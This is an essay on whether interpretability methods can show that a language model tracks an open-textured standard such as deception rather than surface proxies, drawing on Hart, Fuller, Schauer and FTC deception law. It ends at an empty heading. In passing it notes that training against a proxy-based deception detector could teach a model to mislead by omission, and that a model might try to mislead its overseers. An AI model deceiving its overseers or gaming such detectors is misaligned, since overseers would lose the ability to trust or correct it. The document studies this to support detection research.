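# Can interpretability show that a model tracks an open-textured standard and not surface proxies?

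## The question, and how researchers look inside a language model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers who work on large language models, the systems behind assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, use it partly to look for internal traces of evaluative notions, such as whether a statement is deceptive, a decision is unfair, or an act is wrong. These notions are standards, which are norms stated in evaluative terms that somebody has to apply with judgment, case by case. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes most of its conditions before any case arises. Much of the evidence that models track standards comes from short test sentences built on a few patterns, so the models may instead be tracking a more superficial feature that accompanies the standard in those sentences.

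In an invented example, a researcher writes 400 prompts about people selling things, all built from four sentence frames. One frame reads: "The seller knew that the brakes were worn and told the buyer that they were ___. The seller was". The researcher labels the prompt deceptive if the gap is filled with "new" and honest if it is filled with "worn". Other prompts swap in landlords and roofs, or brokers and bonds. Prompts made by filling slots in a few fixed frames are called templated inputs. The researcher runs a language model on all 400, records its internal activity, and trains a simple classifier on half of the recordings to tell deceptive prompts from honest ones. The classifier is almost never wrong on the other half.

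The classifier may have detected deception, or it may have registered only a mismatch between two words. Both would give the same results on these prompts, because a deceptive speaker always reports a different condition from the one they know about, and an honest speaker always reports the same one. Testing on the held-back half cannot distinguish these possibilities, because that half comes from the same four frames. Prompts with other kinds of sellers could. For example, a seller who knows that the brakes are worn might say, truthfully, that a garage inspected the car last week, but leave out what the garage found. This would be deception without a mismatch between words. A seller might also call the worn brakes new as a joke that the buyer understands, which would produce the mismatch without deceiving anyone.

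Real datasets are richer than this, though sometimes only slightly. In *Position* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues examine the evidence behind claims of human-like misbehaviour in AI. They point out that one set of instruction pairs used in deception research relies on repetitive building blocks, and that AI generated most of a companion set of role-play scenarios. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) builds its probes from 57 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, all generated with a language model. Sixteen pairs each target one type of deception, such as the white lie or the bluff.

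### From prompt to answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. After the seller prompt, a researcher can compare the scores for "honest" and "dishonest" and treat the gap between them as the model's verdict.

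In between, the model holds a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and its value after each layer is the token's hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer (leaving out a rescaling step) as

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ + MLPₗ

where *h*ₗ is the hidden state after layer *l*. The attention term is the sum of what several attention heads produce. Attention heads are the units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP term comes from a small conventional network (a multilayer perceptron) that transforms whatever has already arrived at that token. The model's prediction depends only on the hidden state of the last token, so in the seller prompt some heads have to bring information about "worn" and "new" forward to the final "was". And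 because layers only ever add to the vector, a researcher can split a hidden state into the contributions of single heads and ask about each one.

### Reading the hidden states

The classifier in the seller case is a probe, a simple model trained to predict a label from hidden states, without access to the prompt. A probe usually computes a weighted sum of the hidden state vector's entries, *w·h* + *b*, and a high result counts as "deceptive". The weights *w* define a direction in the space of hidden states. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

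Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the ranking is fully reversed. If the held-back half contains 100 deceptive and 100 honest prompts, they form 10,000 pairs of one deceptive and one honest prompt. An AUROC of 0.99 means the probe ranks the deceptive prompt higher in 9,900 of those pairs, but it doesn't measure how well the probe ranks other prompts.

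So a probe yields a correlation between hidden states and labels. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method by Belinkov (2021), describes a well-known check on whether that correlation is genuine, which is to retrain the probe with random labels and see how far its accuracy drops. A probe that merely memorises will do well both times. Belinkov notes that the check suits properties of single words better than properties of whole sentences. It also wouldn't detect a probe that relies on the clash of "worn" and "new", because if the hidden states register that clash, the probe can read it without memorising anything.

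Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It is a second network that researchers train to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of vectors from a large learned set, *h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, with nearly all the weights at zero. Each vector *d* is an SAE feature. To interpret a feature, a person or, often now, another language model reads the inputs on which its weight is highest and writes a label, such as "misleading sales talk". The features describe only the rebuilt hidden state, so they miss whatever the SAE fails to rebuild, and the labels are interpretations. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature can have a coherent label but play no part in what the model computes next.

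### Changing them

Researchers test what causes a model's output by changing part of its internal activity and observing the effect. In activation patching, they run the model on the "new" version of the seller prompt and store the output of one attention head. They then run the "worn" version, replacing that head's output with the stored one. The head's effect is the difference in *M*, the gap between the scores of "dishonest" and "honest", between the ordinary run and the patched run. If patching a head moves the answer towards "dishonest", that head carries part of what distinguishes the two prompts.

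To ablate part of a model, a researcher can set a head's output to zero or to its average, or subtract the hidden state's component along a chosen direction, such as the *w* of a probe. To steer the model, a researcher adds a vector to the hidden state, typically the average hidden state on deceptive prompts minus the average on honest ones, multiplied by a constant. These interventions show a causal effect on the output, for the prompts tried. If an ablation changes nothing, the model may still have used the information, since a redundant route may have preserved the answer. A steering vector can affect several features at once, which makes its effect harder to interpret.

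### Why the test sentences are so uniform

Templates appeal to researchers in good part because they make patching easier. Patching copies activity from a position in one prompt to the corresponding position in another, so the two prompts have to line up. A minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one small edit meant to change the verdict, lines up automatically if both versions have the same number of tokens. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models handle drug names, kept only matched prompts with equal token counts. A rigid format still helps when the counts differ. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes aligning prompts of unequal length by their fixed section markers ("SITUATION", "TASK" and so on) and interpolating between the markers.

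The small edit also serves as an experimental control. If the only change is replacing "worn" with "new", the sentence's topic, length and grammar cannot explain a change in the answer. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) apply this control strictly in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. The two versions in each pair differ by one to three tokens, and pairs about morality use the same sentence templates as pairs about other norms, such as etiquette.

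Templates also make examples easier to label, which may matter most for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that evaluating a detector requires examples that one can confidently call deceptive or honest. They say the field lacks such examples because labelling a realistic case means making claims about a model's beliefs and goals. A template avoids this problem because the label follows from what the frame says the seller knows and what the slot says the seller tells the buyer.

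The seller prompts ask a model to judge someone else's deception. Much of the safety work instead concerns a model that deceives its own user, where no frame states what the speaker knows. Researchers there often label a response deceptive because they told the model to lie. But "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" are different labels, and if they agree on all the data used to fit a probe, the fit cannot show which one the probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this perfect aliasing.

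In return, researchers give up variety, and in particular the hard cases. A frame that fixes the label in advance can only produce cases that are easy to label. The seller with the garage inspection does not fit the slot, and people might well disagree about a version in which the buyer could have asked to see the garage's report. Every prompt also repeats any regularities that the writer of the frame failed to notice. Adding more prompts does not help, because 4,000 sentences on the same four frames contain the same clash of words as 400.

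### Decodable, used, and the standard itself

A report that a model "represents deception" can mean that information about deception can be decoded from the model, that the model uses this information, or that the information tracks deception itself rather than something that accompanies it. People often conflate these claims, which need different evidence.

A probe tests decodability, and only a fairly narrow version of it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes information that is present in a hidden state from information that a linear probe can extract, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent. A successful probe shows that information is available, in the terms of *What do your logits know?* (2026), but not that it has a causal role. Belinkov explains that this gap exists because researchers train the probe after the model, on a different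 task, and nothing in fitting the probe depends on what the model does with the information.

Interventions test whether the model uses the information a probe finds. If a researcher subtracts the probe's direction from the hidden states and the model stops preferring "dishonest" for the seller who says "new", then the verdict depended on something along that direction.

Patching may not show what the verdict depends on, because the edit from "worn" to "new" both creates the clash and changes the verdict. A head that carries the clash could therefore have exactly the same effect under patching as a head that carries a judgment of deception. If a model calls sellers dishonest because two words clash, careful interventions on these prompts will confirm that it uses the clash. The same ambiguity arises with much simpler properties. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a probe for grammatical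 category may mostly detect which word is present and get the category right as a by-product.

Barez and colleagues place interpretability methods on a spectrum from correlational to causal. Methods nearer the causal end give stronger evidence that a model uses some information, but they do not by themselves establish what that information is. Barez and colleagues also say that a probe can properly support the conclusion that a property P is encoded, while warning elsewhere that a probe may succeed by detecting features that merely correlate with P. On templated data, the warning should take precedence, because such a probe shows at most that the model encodes something that agrees with P on those prompts.

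Philosophers have also discussed this problem. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property. Two of them are that the system uses the information and that the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. A hidden state that responds strongly to the joking seller might be mistakenly recording deception or accurately recording a clash between two words, and nobody can call it a mistake before knowing which property it represents. (*Representation in large language models* itself drops the requirement that error be possible, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing.) Herrmann and Levinstein raise the same doubt about truth. Even if true and false sentences form separate clusters in a model's hidden states, the separation may capture some property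 other than truth.

### What a detector would have to detect

A proxy is any feature that agrees with the standard on the cases studied but can differ from it elsewhere. Finding one may interest someone who is curious about how a model works, but it is a liability for someone who has to rely on a detector. Smith and colleagues say developers would like a method that warns of strategic deception without necessarily needing evidence from the model's behaviour, for use in safety tests, in deployment and in training. Developers want such a detector because they lack other evidence, so they may have nothing to check it against. If it responds to the clash of words, it will miss the seller with the garage inspection without any sign of an error, and it may flag a novelist's dialogue. Gupta and colleagues list high-stakes vocabulary, villainous personas, role-play and negative sentiment as things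 a deception probe might be responding to, and they worry about deployment and regulatory decisions that rest on such evidence. Training could make matters worse, because if developers penalise a model whenever the clash detector fires, one easy way for the model to avoid the penalty is to mislead by omission.

A reasonable reply is that a filter need not understand anything. Barez and colleagues make a version of this argument, saying that a safety filter has to flag danger, and for that purpose it can be enough that the information is there, whatever the mechanism. This seems right for a filter that will only receive inputs like those it was built on, since a proxy that always matches the standard on those inputs does the same job. The disagreement is then about how long the proxy will keep matching the standard. Deception has what legal theorists call open texture, meaning that cases can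 always arise that its settled uses do not decide, so no set of frames can cover them all in advance. A model trying to mislead its overseers would be one source of new cases.

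## Open texture, rules and standards in legal theory

Legal theorists took the idea of open texture from the philosophy of language. Friedrich Waismann introduced it in "Verifiability" (1945), where he argued that observation cannot conclusively verify ordinary statements about the physical world. In one of his examples, which Shapiro and Roberts (2019) discuss in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, someone says there is a cat next door. A visitor sees the animal, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and the way people have used the word "cat" doesn't determine which.

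Waismann thought that even a technical word like "gold" has this weakness. A substance might pass every chemical test for gold and also give off a new sort of radiation. People define gold well enough to tell it from the other metals they know, which suits their purposes, but they leave the concept undefined in directions nobody has had reason to consider. Even though no such substance exists, its possibility means that no definition covers every case, so no finite set of checks could make it certain that the thing next door is a cat.

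On Shapiro and Roberts's more formal definition, a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether P applies to *a*. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, adds that Waismann exempted logic and mathematics from open texture. A definition can completely fix what counts as a natural number because it generates the numbers one after another and leaves nothing to discover about what they are.

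Open texture differs from vagueness, although people often use the words interchangeably. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because speakers already hesitate over familiar cases. A stipulation can remove or at least reduce vagueness. Shapiro and Roberts, for example, suggest counting a man as tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. No stipulation can remove open texture, because the person stipulating can't foresee where the next doubt will arise. Both differ from ambiguity, in which a word such as "bank" has two or more separate meanings and the context usually shows which one the speaker intends.

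Open texture can lead to ambiguity, as the word "mother" illustrates. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg was also the woman who carried the child. Once doctors could separate these roles, the old use of the word did not determine which woman was the mother. Shapiro and Roberts say that speakers can decide the new case, let the word acquire more than one sense, or coin terms such as "gestational mother".

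Ben-Yami, writing in *Philosophical Investigations*, objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Perhaps "cat" has a settled meaning and the visitor just doesn't know enough about the animal. Followers of Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke make a related objection about words for natural kinds. If "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, then scientists can discover whether the strange substance is gold, and nobody needs to decide. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but reply that people classify things for many purposes besides science. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce even though biologists group them with oranges. The objection also seems weaker for "unfair" or "reasonable" than for "gold", because it is hard to say what underlying nature scientists would look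 for.

### The core and the penumbra

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought these ideas into law. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the example of a legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart says that a general word must have a core of settled meaning for people to communicate, and that a penumbra of debatable cases surrounds this core. A judge cannot deduce the answer to a penumbral case from the rule alone, because someone must first decide whether the thing counts as a vehicle.

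Hart was answering the American legal realists, who stressed how little legal rules determine what courts decide. Hart thought they had generalised from difficult appeals. Schauer (2008) notes in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that at least one realist, Karl Llewellyn, saw this danger and said that litigated cases are to ordinary disputes what homicidal mania is to normal life. Templated inputs have the opposite sampling problem, because they contain only core cases.

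The 1958 article also describes a bad way to decide penumbral cases. A judge picks three features of a standard vehicle: people normally use it on land, it can carry a person, and it can propel itself. The judge treats these features as necessary and sufficient in every context, whatever the consequences. By this test, an electric toy car counts as a vehicle, but a bicycle and an airplane do not. Critics called such judges slaves to logic, but Hart points out that logic does not determine which features to pick. The judge took them from the typical case and mistook features that vehicles usually have for the ones that matter in a park.

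Hart developed the argument in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961), and gave two reasons why even an ideal legislature could not settle every case in advance. The first is ignorance of fact. Nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances, which is close to Waismann's point. The second, which goes beyond Waismann, is indeterminacy of aim. The people who banned vehicles had decided that quiet in the park was worth the loss of cars and buses. They had not decided whether it was also worth disappointing a child with an electric toy car, because the question had not occurred to them. Whoever decides the toy car case therefore completes the aim as well as interpreting a word. Similarly, when someone labels a truly penumbral test case, the label partly records a choice, so disagreeing with it is not necessarily a mistake.

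Schauer complains that Hart's wording encouraged lawyers to equate open texture with vagueness. Vagueness produces foreseeable borderline cases, such as bicycles and roller skates under Hart's rule against vehicles in the park, or dusk under a rule that requires headlights after dark. Open texture concerns cases that nobody foresaw, including ones that look clear until they arise. Schauer's example, from the philosopher J. L. Austin, is a bird that meets every criterion for being a goldfinch and then explodes.

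### Fuller's reply

Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, replied to Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) challenges the idea that the ordinary meaning of words explains why some cases are easy, but not the idea that others are hard. Suppose some local patriots want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other residents think it an eyesore and appeal to the rule against vehicles. Fuller thinks nobody can tell whether the truck falls in the core or the penumbra without considering what the rule is for. On this account, an ordinary car is an easy case only because every plausible purpose leads to the same result. A noisy car has to stay out whether the rule protects quiet or the safety of people out walking.

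Fuller's other example is a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. An officer arrests two men. One is a passenger sitting upright and snoring gently while he waits at 3 a.m. for a delayed train. The other has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but has not yet fallen asleep. Fuller doubts that a judge would be unfaithful to the law by fining the second man and releasing the passenger, even though only the passenger was asleep.

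Schauer, who defends much of Hart's position, thinks Fuller was wrong about language. Hart's argument never depended on reading single words in isolation, and the truck is a good counterexample because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have cited the rule against them, so the words carry some meaning before anyone asks about their purpose. Schauer adds that an English-speaking lawyer who knows nothing about insolvency can understand much of a New Zealand insolvency statute on a first reading. The station example serves Fuller better than the truck, because the passenger was certainly asleep, while one can argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle.

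In a 1983 preface, Hart conceded that a legal system might separate core from penumbra by a rule's purpose instead of its language. The remaining dispute was whether law must work this way, as Fuller believed, or only may. Schauer finds support for both views. American judges often do what Fuller described, but many drivers who see a "No Vehicles in the Park" sign simply turn around.

Schauer seems right about language, but Fuller's account of easy cases raises a difficulty that his defence does not resolve. A judge who follows a rule's wording and a judge who follows its purpose will both exclude the family car. An observer who saw only their verdicts could not tell them apart, however many such cases they decided. The observer would need a case where wording and purpose conflict, such as the truck on the pedestal or the passenger who falls asleep waiting for a train.

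### Exceptions that nobody listed

A norm is defeasible if it can give way to exceptions that nobody listed in advance. In *The Concept of Law*, Hart treated legal rules as always open to a further "unless", so defeasibility can seem to be the same thing as open texture.

Schauer argues that the two differ. Speakers no longer know what to call the goldfinch after it explodes, but the rule's wording clearly covers the passenger who dozes off, even though many people dislike the result. *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889, is a real example of the second problem. Elmer Palmer killed his grandfather, who had named him in his will. No word in the statute was unclear, and judges on both sides agreed that, read literally, it gave Palmer the property. The majority still refused to let him inherit.

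Courts do not always make such exceptions. Schauer cites *United States v. Locke*, in which a federal statute required filing "prior to December 31". The Supreme Court enforced those words despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st. In *On the Open Texture of Law* (2011), Schauer concludes that defeasibility is a contingent feature of certain rules in certain legal systems. A society can deny its officials the power to add exceptions and accept some bad results, perhaps because it distrusts the officials more than it distrusts the rule. Open texture in Waismann's sense is unavoidable, because no society can foresee every case.

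Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains where the bad results come from. A rule-maker has a purpose, or justification, and picks out a class of facts that usually bears on it. The rule is therefore a generalisation, and it will cover some cases where the purpose is absent (it is over-inclusive) and miss some where the purpose is present (it is under-inclusive). If the ban on sleeping exists to stop people from using the station as a home, the snoring passenger is an over-inclusion and the man with the blanket is an under-inclusion. The generalisation becomes a rule in the full sense when it is entrenched, meaning that officials apply it even where they can see that it does not serve its purpose. An official who drops the generalisation whenever it misfires is using it only as a rule of thumb and deciding cases by the purpose.

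### Rules and standards

Hart used "rule" broadly, but *How to Do Things with Standards* notes that American jurists mean something narrower when they contrast rules with standards. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, gave one of the best-known statements of the contrast. At one extreme, a rule requires an official to respond in a fixed way to a few easily recognisable facts, for example by treating anyone under 21 as unable to make a binding contract. At the other, a standard refers directly to an aim of the legal order, such as "good faith", "due care" or "fairness". If the age limit is meant to excuse people too immature to exercise free will, it will wrongly release some mature 20-year-olds from their contracts and wrongly hold some immature 22-year-olds to theirs. Kennedy also argued that the dispute over legal form is political, since a preference for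 rules tends to accompany individualism and a preference for standards tends to accompany altruism. One can accept his account of the two forms without this political thesis.

Economists of law have a different way of drawing the line. For Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, what matters is when somebody works out the content of the law. With a rule, a legislature or agency does this before people act. With a standard, much of the work remains for a court afterwards, and in the meantime people have to predict what the court will decide. This leads to an argument about costs. Suppose that a rule costs *F*ᵣ to draft and *c*ᵣ each time someone applies it, that the figures for a standard are *F*ₛ and *c*ₛ, and that people apply the norm *n* times. Drafting a rule costs more, because somebody has to research the answer in advance, but each use is cheaper. The rule then costs less overall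 when

*n* > (*F*ᵣ − *F*ₛ) / (*c*ₛ − *c*ᵣ)

If the rule costs an extra $1 million to draft and saves $10 per use, it pays for itself after 100,000 uses. Rules therefore suit conduct that often recurs in similar forms, such as driving, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied. People are also more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act.

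Kaplow also separates timing from complexity. Critics who call rules crude often compare a simple rule with a complicated standard. But a rule can be very detailed, and a court can apply a standard by looking at only one or two facts. So adding detail to a rule does not make it a standard, though it may make its errors less frequent.

Sullivan (1992), in *The Justices of Rules and Standards*, used the distinction to explain divisions within the US Supreme Court that did not follow the usual split between liberals and conservatives. In Sullivan's account, a rule limits the decision-maker to certain triggering facts, while a standard has the decision-maker apply the background principle directly. Supporters of either can appeal to fairness, since a rule prevents an official from favouring friends and a standard allows an official to notice that two people the rule would treat alike are in very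 different positions.

### A speed limit and "drive reasonably"

Kaplow illustrates the contrast between rules and standards with speeding. A legislature that wants to prevent dangerous driving could adopt a rule, such as a limit of 60 miles per hour, or a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed.

The limit forbids driving at 65 on a straight, dry, empty road at dawn, where the danger is slight, but permits 55 in thick fog, where the danger is great. A competent judge applying the standard would get both cases right. But the driver has to make the judgment first, perhaps wrongly, and one police officer may stop a car that another would ignore. Drivers may also not know what speed is legal. For a time, a Montana statute required only that driving be "reasonable and prudent", but the state's supreme court struck it down as too vague in 1998.

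Suppose that out of 1,000 drivers, 30 are driving dangerously, 100 are above the speed limit, and 20 are doing both. The limit misses 10 dangerous drivers and catches 80 harmless ones, which makes 90 errors. Officials applying the standard make 50 errors if they misjudge 5% of drivers, but 100 if they misjudge 10%, in which case the limit does better. So the choice depends partly on how well people can apply the standard, and a legislature that doubts its officials' judgment has a good reason to prefer the limit.

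Anyone who knows the limit and its purpose can predict that it will give wrong results on empty roads and in fog, whereas the officials' errors depend on who was judging and may show no such pattern. A legislature could reduce the limit's errors by adding lower speeds for rain and poor visibility. Waismann's argument implies that it could never remove them all, because someone will eventually meet a condition that the drafters did not list. Under the standard, officials can weigh that condition along with the others. Hart gives the example of a driver taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. A rule that drivers must always stop, look and listen would need an exception for this driver, but "take reasonable care" would not, because not stopping may well be reasonable.

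Hart thought that even a very general standard has indisputable examples at the extremes, such as a charge for a vital service so high that no one could call it fair. Schauer doubts this for the vaguest legal phrases, such as "unreasonable" searches, which may be all penumbra, with no clear cases, if one sets precedent aside. Hart seems right at least about reasonable speed and deception. Driving 90 miles per hour past a school at closing time is clearly unreasonable, and a seller who knows that the brakes are worn but tells the buyer they are new is clearly deceiving the buyer.

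### How the two forms converge

In practice, rules and standards are less distinct than the theory suggests. Schauer has argued that officials applying a rule tend to add exceptions until it works much like a standard, while officials applying a standard tend to build tests and sub-rules so that they don't have to judge every case afresh. Schauer's *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (2005) calls the second tendency "rulification". Courts also make standards more rule-like through precedent, as Hart observed, because each decision about what care was due in one situation guides the next. *Surveying the "Forms of Doctrine" on the Bright Line Balancing Test Continuum* describes the forms in between, which include rules with escape hatches and lists of factors for a judge to weigh.

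The duty of care at railway crossings shows how rulification, the turning of a standard into rules, can go wrong. In 1927 Justice Holmes, writing for the US Supreme Court, held that a driver who could not otherwise tell whether a train was near must stop and get out of the vehicle to look. This was a reasonable summary of what care requires at some crossings. Seven years later Justice Cardozo, writing for the same court, limited the ruling because at other crossings getting out is useless or more dangerous than driving on. The Supreme Court has sometimes gone further and forbidden lower courts to rulify a standard. Coenen, in the *Yale Law Journal*, warns that these prohibitions are themselves rules and can freeze the development of the law.

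Convergence also affects what we can ask of a person or machine said to follow a standard. Experienced judges use shortcuts, and using one does not by itself show that a judge has lost sight of the standard. Holmes's test and a real concern for safety lead to the same verdict at most crossings, so the case that matters is a crossing where getting out of the vehicle is dangerous. Cardozo could see that Holmes's test failed there because he still had the standard to compare it with.

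### From rules to proxies

A proxy is related to a standard much as a rule is related to its purpose. In both cases, something fairly easy to recognise stands in for something that takes judgment. The clash between "worn" and "new" in the seller prompts corresponds to sleep in Fuller's railway station example. Like the snoring passenger, a seller who calls the brakes new as an obvious joke shows the outward sign without violating the standard. A seller who mentions the garage inspection but leaves out its result is like the man with the blanket.

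If the comparison holds, agreement with a standard in ordinary cases is weak evidence of tracking it, however many cases there are. A more elaborate proxy, like a more detailed speed limit, would differ from the standard in fewer cases and so be harder to detect, but there is no reason to expect it to always match.

The most informative cases are unusual ones that still have a clear verdict. The hardest cases are in the penumbra, but it is a poor place to look for informative ones, because if competent people disagree about whether a statement was deceptive, neither answer exposes a proxy. By contrast, people who understand the joke agree that the joking seller deceived nobody, so a detector that fires anyway has made an error its designers can recognise. Courts have developed more specific tests for deception and unfairness that help to find such cases, and researchers have begun to give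 language models problems like the rule against vehicles in the park.

The comparison has a limit. A legislature that sets a speed limit knowingly accepts that the rule will sometimes give the wrong result, because publishing a number lets drivers know in advance what the police will enforce. Nobody chose or published the proxy that a model or a probe may have picked up from its training data, so it lacks the usual defence of a crude rule, that people can predict how it will apply.

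## How deception and unfairness are judged in law

In US consumer protection law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce without saying what makes an act deceptive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decides that case by case. An administrative law judge at the agency usually hears a complaint first. The agency's commissioners can reverse the judge, and a company that loses can ask a federal court of appeals to review the decision. The judge, the commissioners and the court all give written reasons, so the record shows how people apply these standards to conduct that nobody designed to be easy to judge.

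### What the Commission has to find

The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter to Congress that summarised the decided cases, sets out three elements of deception. First, there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, even if it has not misled anyone. Second, the Commission judges this from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, the representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. Two commissioners dissented from the statement.

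Whether a practice is deceptive depends on how reasonable consumers would understand it. A baker can sell "Danish pastry" made in America even if a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a practice that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is deceptive, even if most people understand it correctly.

The test for unfairness comes from a 1980 FTC policy statement, and Congress wrote it into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. One of the statement's examples is a company whose servicemen took apart people's furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. This coercion would be unfair even if the servicemen told no lies.

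These elements divide one large judgment into smaller ones and identify what the decision-maker has to examine. They don't turn the standard into a rule, because somebody still has to decide what is "reasonable", "substantial" or "material". To decide whether an advertisement is deceptive, the Commission has to ask what its audience would believe after seeing it, and it can't work that out from a list of the words in the advertisement.

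### Why Congress did not write a list

The 1914 statute banned "unfair methods of competition", and Congress extended the ban to unfair and deceptive practices in 1938. A 1914 conference report said that if Congress tried to define the forbidden methods, it "would undertake an endless task". According to the FTC's 1980 statement, Congress thought that any list would soon be out of date or leave loopholes for easy evasion. The concern about a list going out of date is Hart's ignorance of fact. The concern about loopholes adds the assumption that some people will look for whatever the drafters missed.

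The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. R. F. Keppel & Bro., Inc* (1934) concerned a sales practice that fit no established category of unfair competition. Keppel sold penny candy, including an assortment that the Third Circuit (1933) described as 120 identical-looking chocolates, four with a penny hidden inside. The Supreme Court's opinion, on FindLaw, accepted that the practice involved no fraud or deception and that competitors could do the same. Keppel argued that the practice therefore fell outside every class that the Court had let the Commission forbid. The Court refused to confine the Commission to practices that had already come before the Court, or to "fixed and unyielding categories", and treated a lottery aimed at children as unfair.

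In *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972), the Supreme Court quoted, apparently with approval, three criteria for unfairness that the Federal Trade Commission had published in 1964. The criteria are whether a practice offends established public policy, whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injures consumers or competitors. They can be applied to any conduct, so they leave the list of unfair practices open.

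Such broad criteria also gave the Commission wide discretion. According to a later FTC account of the doctrine, the agency misused its power in the 1970s by legislating against perceived violations of public policy, which alarmed Congress. In its 1980 statement, the Commission made consumer injury the main test. It also dropped immorality as a separate ground, reasoning that truly unethical conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy anyway.

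### True statements that mislead

In the 1980s, Kraft was losing sales to cheaper imitation cheese slices. It responded with advertisements telling parents that each of its Singles was made from five ounces of milk, and linking the milk to the calcium that children's bones need. Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice, but processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium, and most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Kraft's. In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), the Seventh Circuit upheld the Commission's finding that the campaign falsely implied both that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and that it had more than most imitation slices.

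Kraft had tried to fix the ads by changing "has five ounces" to "is made from five ounces" and later adding a caption saying that a slice had 70% of the calcium in five ounces of milk. The administrative law judge found these changes too confusing and inconspicuous to correct the impression, so the ads remained deceptive even with the true figure on the screen.

The Commission named four features that conveyed the calcium claim in the first set of ads, including the word "has" and a picture of milk filling a glass to the five-ounce mark. Kraft objected that a second set, built around a school class picture, had only one of the four. The Seventh Circuit answered that the second set did not need to have them all. The four features explained the finding about the first set but did not define deception, so someone who used them as a checklist could have missed the second set.

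In an earlier case, the complaint accused the manufacturer of the painkiller Anacin of advertising the drug's superiority as "established". That word generally did not appear in the ads, but the Commission called this immaterial because many of the ads, taken as a whole, conveyed that somebody had proved the drug superior.

Sellers can also exaggerate without deceiving anyone. The Commission generally ignores "puffery", meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, but it has no list of safe exaggerations. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery. The Commission accepted that people often call things miracles loosely, but it ruled against the company because the phrase, alongside other grossly exaggerated claims, would make buyers more inclined to believe the antenna was superior.

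Fine print alone does not settle whether an advertisement is deceptive. The Commission reached opposite verdicts on it in a single case, which concerned Litton Industries' advertisements about its surveys of service technicians. The Commission found one headline misleading even though fine print disclosed that the survey covered only agencies authorised by Litton. But it accepted fine print reading "Litton and one other brand", because that qualification had only limited relevance.

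### The same words to a different audience

If a seller targets a particular group, the Commission asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. It judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know, and it recognises that terminally ill people may be particularly susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. For example, a drug company might write, "Most patients in our first trial improved." Oncologists would know how little a first trial can show, but dying patients might reasonably take this to mean that the drug will probably help them. The sentence could therefore be deceptive in a leaflet for patients and acceptable in a letter to their doctors.

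Whether silence is deceptive also depends on context. A dealer sold late-model cars without disclosing that they had been rental or driver-education cars. The FTC found this misleading, partly because buyers who pay close to list price are likely to assume that a car has had no such use. In another case, the FTC dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers assumed the goods were handmade by Alaskan natives.

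### An omission that was unfair but not deceptive

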